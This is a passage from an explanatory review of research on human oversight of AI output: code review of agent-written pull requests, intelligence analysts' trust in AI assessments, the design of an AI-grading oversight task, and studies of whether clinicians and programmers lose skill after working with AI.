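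The theory is a set of hypotheses based on texts by people who chose to write about the subject, including companies with something to sell, and some of the texts may be AI-written. In the researchers' own GitHub data, the share of merged pull requests by AI agents that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. A superficial review counts as a review in these data, so they don't refute the complaint about shallow reading, but they do suggest that merging agents' code without human review was partly an early habit.

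Even this comparison depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only one to examine the code. Agents' code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

### What intelligence analysts have to defend

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), interviewed experienced analysts in UK defence intelligence. They used cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a real task to find out what the expert noticed, expected and decided. Each analyst described a memorable piece of work from start to finish. The published results cover six analysts, whose specialties included cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups.

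The analysts described their ordinary work, not the oversight of AI, but their accounts show what an AI-assisted assessment would have to support. Four of the six described recording their judgments and caveats and keeping an audit trail back to the original reports. Four described colleagues challenging a hypothesis by making the analyst argue for it. Four described weighing how credible or likely a hypothesis was. Analysts who didn't mention one of these practices may well follow it too, since each talked about only one task.

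An analyst who signs a draft written by an AI can check whether its citations exist. She will find it harder to defend the draft to a colleague who asks why she rejected another explanation, because she didn't reject it herself. CISpaces and REASON avoid this problem because they work on the analyst's own argument.

The people who receive assessments also have to decide how far to trust them. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this for the British government in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, written at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used the output of an imaginary AI classifier to decide how to respond to an invented threat to an election.

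In the interviews and focus groups, participants generally agreed that a finished assessment usually needs to include little about AI beyond the fact that it was used. The analyst remains responsible for judging how reliable the system was. Hughes and colleagues propose that she start with detailed information about the system, such as its error rates and where its training data came from. She would reduce this to two measures, the system's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single confidence rating, which she would have to defend even though somebody else built the system.

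The senior officials wanted more than a rating. They questioned the AI's output much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. They were more willing to believe an AI about what had happened than about why, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

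The exercise took place in January 2024, so officials may since have become more comfortable with AI. Asking for confirmation is still a sensible rule if the second source is independent. If an AI had summarized Curveball's claims about Iraqi weapons, a human-written report also based on Curveball would have seemed to confirm them. Hughes and colleagues also warn that checking an AI's output by hand can use up the time the AI saved.

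An AI's explanations help only if they suit the people who use them. Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta made this point in the Turing Institute's 2022 report on human-machine teaming, after consulting people in the field. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the report noted that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics, while analysts' use of a system's output depends heavily on their expertise and working conditions. For example, a list of the variables that most influenced a prediction wouldn't help an analyst explain to a minister why a source is credible.

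*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes treating AI systems as intelligence sources, with track records and random checks, when nobody can fully explain how they work. The report came out of workshops that SCSP and an Australian partner held for national security and technology experts in Washington and Canberra in late 2023 and early 2024. The proposal is attractive because analysts already know how to doubt a source. But a track record requires knowing which past outputs were right, and analysts rarely find out.

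### The value of tedious reading

Intelligence practitioners at the workshops worried about an AI that showed them only the most relevant reports. They saw expertise as a by-product of sorting through reports, because they learned about the surrounding events from the marginal ones and sometimes found a connection nobody was looking for.

Hepenstal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their interviews. Analysts who regularly read routine reports learn what is normal, so they can recognize what is unusual. Software that extracted names and places from the reports into a database would save analysts work, but might make them less able to notice changes. The researchers inferred this about hypothetical software and did not test it.

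Developers made much the same point about code. One interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues had built an AI review agent but hesitated to let it run unattended, because reviewing was the main way to keep track of what was happening in the product. People in two different jobs describe the same drawback of triage, which would not show up in a test of whether the AI picked the right reports or files.

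### Twelve graders and work design theory

The people in these studies mostly described oversight from memory, but in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants oversaw an AI and then discussed the experience. They were twelve students and researchers in computer science or psychology, all with grading experience, in four groups of three. Each had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI had given to 82 student answers. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to do this.

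Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or lazy. Part of the frustration came from the time limit, which allowed only about 15 seconds an answer. But the participants also said they had slipped back into the job they knew, and nobody had made clear what an overseer should do instead.

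Faas and colleagues interpret these reactions with work design theory, which studies how a job's tasks, relationships and responsibilities affect people's motivation and well-being. They use the SMART model, named after five characteristics of good work.

| Characteristic | What good work provides | Problem for the graders | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulating | Variety and problems that require skill | Rechecking easy answers was dull | Highlight unusual and borderline answers |
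| Mastery | A clear task and feedback on performance | They were unsure whether to grade or oversee | Show what each intervention changed |
| Autonomous | Control over timing and methods | They had freedom but no clear role | Let them choose what to examine, within limits |
| Relational | Contact with others and a sense of helping them | They had little contact with students or other graders | Let them comment to students and share odd answers |
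| Tolerable | Manageable demands that don't conflict | They felt responsible for every grade | Set smaller goals and show progress |

Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs self-control and fitting intentions. According to work design theory, these qualities depend partly on the job, so an organization that finds its overseers inattentive should look at the task before blaming the people.

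When the groups designed their own interfaces on paper, some left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it tempted them to regrade each one. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Both ideas move the overseer away from approving outputs one by one, the standard task in a machine-centered design.

Other preferences would have made the work more pleasant without necessarily catching more errors. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another, who checked answers with full marks, felt bad about taking points away. Overseers who follow such feelings will correct only the marks that are too low. Some participants wanted to check the answers that were easiest or most fun. Another wanted to start with those on which the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". That would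 make the work more meaningful, but it is also triage, and it could leave unread the answers that the AI graded confidently but wrongly.

Two groups gave the AI a character, in one case a penguin that danced at good answers. Faas and colleagues warn that a humanlike AI could make overseers more biased or too reliant on it. They derived twelve points for designers to consider but did not measure how many grading errors anyone found, so we don't know which ideas would improve oversight. A 20-minute session also can't show what happens to motivation after six months in the job.

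### What overseers prefer and what they catch

Overseers in all three fields want access to the reasons and facts behind what they approve. Code reviewers ask for the author's intent, and analysts need a way to trace findings to the original reports. The physicians who approved AI drafts in Google's study wanted more direct contact with patients. These are reasons to prefer human-centered features, since an AI's finished answer often leaves this information out.

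However, few of these overseers ask to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the most common use of AI in reviewing was to understand a change and guide the review (79%), which usually means consulting it before forming a view. Developers at WirelessCar generally preferred to see the AI's review first, and the graders wanted to see how confident the AI was. An organization that lets overseers choose will therefore probably end up showing them the AI's judgment first, even though people in the food experiment resisted wrong advice best in the designs they liked least.

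That order could still be right where the AI is strong, but overseers' preference for it doesn't show whether they catch more errors with it.

Their judgments of their own work have a similar weakness. The 78% who thought AI had improved their reviews may be right, but in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers' confidence poorly predicted how many defects their reviews listed. Many participants in the eye-tracking study also reported reading more closely, but the study found little sign of it.

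People can report only the AI errors they noticed. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% said that, at least half the time, AI comments failed to catch all the important issues. They knew this because they or a colleague had found the issues the AI missed. Their answers leave out any issues that both the AI and the people missed. To estimate those, a company could plant known defects in a few ordinary pull requests, block those requests from being merged, and compare what reviewers caught with what they thought they had caught.

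## Studies of skill after working with AI

Some code reviewers and intelligence practitioners worried about losing the knowledge that lets them notice a problem. Losing that knowledge is different from being swayed by an AI's answer in a particular case. A study can test whether a doctor still concludes "heart failure" when the software suggests COPD, or whether she can make that diagnosis without the software after using it for a year. The experiments on diagnosis and image reading ran the first kind of test, usually within one or two sessions. Far fewer studies have tested what people can do alone after working with an AI.

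### How checking could weaken skill

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer use. For people who check an AI's work, the argument runs as follows:

1. Practice maintains a skill, especially when feedback follows. A radiologist who decides that a shadow is harmless, then learns that it was a cancer, can correct how she reads the next one.
2. Checking usually involves less practice. A reviewer can approve a correct draft without working through the case.
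3. Checking also brings less useful feedback. If the approved draft turns out to be right, she learns that the AI was right, but not whether she would have been.
4. As her skill fades, she gets more cases wrong on her own, including some of those the AI gets wrong. She then catches fewer of its errors.

In the earlier human-first example, the person started with the right answer in 75 of the 100 cases the AI got wrong and kept it in 80% of those 75, for a catch rate of 60%. If her skill faded and she started with the right answer in only 65 cases, the catch rate would fall to 52%. If she also became less confident and gave way to 30% of wrong challenges instead of 20%, it would fall to about 46%.

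Someone whose skill declines while working with an AI might not notice, because their results with the AI could stay good. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher while using an AI than they did afterwards without it.

In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) turns a similar argument into a mathematical model of people judging whether evidence supports a claim. In the model, each attempt to check the evidence strengthens a person's grasp of the relevant rule, even if the attempt fails. Reading a correct explanation without checking adds only a small fraction as much, and that grasp weakens over time. Because people check less when they trust the AI, an assistant that is always right could leave them less skilled than one known to make mistakes. So far, only simulations support the model. It also assumes that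 people get a correct explanation after every case, but doctors seldom get one and intelligence analysts almost never do.

A human-first design should give people more practice, since they work out an answer every time, but it doesn't guarantee good feedback. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis and the AI agrees with it, that agreement can reinforce her mistake.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

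During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen as the camera passes, so the work is AI-first. Four Polish centers introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial, using it on some days and not on others.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

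| | Before, without AI | After, without AI | After, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but it could have several explanations besides lost skill.

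- **A change in patients and workload.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. The endoscopists may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients were also about three years younger, and the adjustment for age only separated those under 60 from the rest.
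- **Regression to the mean.** The rate fell most at the two centers where it had been highest, in one case from 39.7% to about 28%. Unusually high rates tend to fall back without any particular cause.
- **Less effort on days without AI.** Endoscopists who had got used to the marks may have searched less carefully when the software was off, while keeping the ability to search well.

The last column of the table complicates the explanation that the endoscopists lost skill. Even with AI, they found adenomas in fewer patients than they previously had without it, although this difference was not statistically significant. Their own searching may have deteriorated by more than the software could make up for. But a change in patients or workload that lowered both rates in the second period seems at least as likely.

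Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. To rule out other trends, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time. The same reasoning suggests that lost ability is a less likely explanation than reduced effort. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

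### Norwegian endoscopists after the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimeters.

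| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary decline would fit the explanation based on effort.

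The trial can't rule out a real loss, however. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 months between the first and last phases, during which they could have improved anyway, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

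Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted detection over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

### Programmers learning a new library

The best randomized evidence is about learning a new skill rather than keeping an existing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. All could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. They had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts,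 reading code and finding bugs, which are skills a reviewer of AI-written code needs.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, probably because people without AI had more practice at debugging. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user.

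The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted nearly everyone into six patterns of use.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
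| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who worked without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. The people in the top row let the AI answer first and still learned the most, which suggests that what people do with an answer can matter more than when they see it, though there were only two people in that row. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable.

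Over half the participants had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior in its own summary, so the result is not only about beginners. However, they worked for about an hour and had no need to use Trio again. They took the quiz immediately afterward, so it didn't measure what they would remember months later.

An older experiment found no loss of skill. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with an AI code generator did slightly better on a test a week later than those who had trained without one, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI group had modified code by hand during training, so they still got unaided practice.

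### How much research measures skill directly

Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 for research on AI and clinical reasoning, explicitly including studies of unassisted performance after exposure to AI. The review found direct evidence on such performance only in the Polish study, and classed that evidence as an early signal.

"Only one" is slightly too low, because the Norwegian trial had appeared eleven weeks before the final search. A single author chose the sources and did not try to cover everything. Even with the studies by Pedersen and Okumura, though, all the direct evidence on clinicians here comes from one procedure. None of it concerns diagnosis from a patient's history, which is the skill the doctor in the COPD example would need.

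*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) offers a reason for the shortage. Controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale at which people use AI. Usage records cover that scale but don't show what people learned.

### Human-first and AI-first practice

No published trial appears to have compared how well clinicians, programmers or intelligence analysts perform without AI after human-first work and after AI-first work. The claim that human-first designs preserve skill over months is therefore an inference from the mechanism.

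*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarizes the closest test, an experiment in which 552 adult members of the US public practiced judging ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict first. A second group saw the evidence and gave their own judgment before seeing the verdict, and a third practiced without AI. About eight days later, 474 of the 552 participants judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI.

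Participants who had judged the claims before seeing the AI's verdict did no better than those who had seen the verdict first. Their odds of a correct answer were 21% lower, with a confidence interval from 38% lower to almost equal. This is evidence against a large advantage from judging first, at least in this setting. But participants practiced on only ten claims, and the AI was always right, so they never had to catch an error.

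The form of the AI's help may matter more than whether people decide before seeing it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina studied how people learn about nutrition from an AI. As Trattner describes their three experiments, people learned from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practiced mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than those who practiced without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. Both results favor designs that supply evidence or criticism and leave the conclusion to the person.

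Feedback is also worth testing separately. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyzes Cabitza and Vicente's study of 289 medical students, some of whom found out after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that learning depended on the kind of support. But "positive" was the correct answer to every case in the reanalyzed part of the later test, so a student could score well just by answering "positive" more often.

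### When a skill may not need preserving

A skill may not be worth the effort of keeping if an AI is better at it. Few people regret losing their speed at long division, and Trattner accepts that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. This argument is sound under certain conditions.

- **The AI does the whole job better, including the unusual cases.** Colonoscopy software can mark only what the doctor brings into view, so she still needs the skill of inspecting the bowel thoroughly. Intelligence agencies can rarely confirm even that their AI is better.
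- **The AI is available whenever someone needs the skill.** A hospital whose software can fail during a night shift needs doctors who can manage without it.
- **Something other than the person's skill catches the AI's errors.** Programmers can afford to forget the exact form of a command, because the program fails visibly if they get it wrong. A missing check on who may view an invoice causes no such failure.
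- **People don't need the skill for other work.** Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because an AI query or web search easily corrects errors of syntax. They kept debugging because people need it to supervise AI-written code.

Human oversight often fails the third condition. If a hospital relies on a doctor to catch an AI's errors, it can't let her skill lapse just because the AI is better on average.

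However, having doctors practice without AI to keep their skill could mean more missed polyps. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it. Practicing on recorded cases and simulations avoids this risk to patients, though it may not exercise every part of the skill.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly audit performance without AI, but says nobody yet knows how often to do this or how large a decline an audit could detect. A rough calculation suggests that a center would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 40 each, so an audit over a similar period could detect a decline across many doctors but not identify which ones needed more practice.
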